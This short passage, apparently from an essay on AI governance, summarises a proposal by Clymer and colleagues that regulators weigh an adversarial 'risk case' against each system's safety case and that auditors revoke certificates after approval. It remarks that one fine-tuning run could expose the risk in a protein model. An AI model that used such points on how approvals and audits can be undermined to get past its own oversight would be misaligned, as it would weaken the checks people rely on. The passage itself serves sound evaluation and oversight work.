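Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" against each system alongside its safety case, as in a trial. They also recommend that auditors keep checking after approval and revoke certificates that no longer hold. A risk case would help most where a claim depends on what attackers can do. For the protein model, someone could make the risk case with a single fine-tuning run before the auditor signed the certificate.
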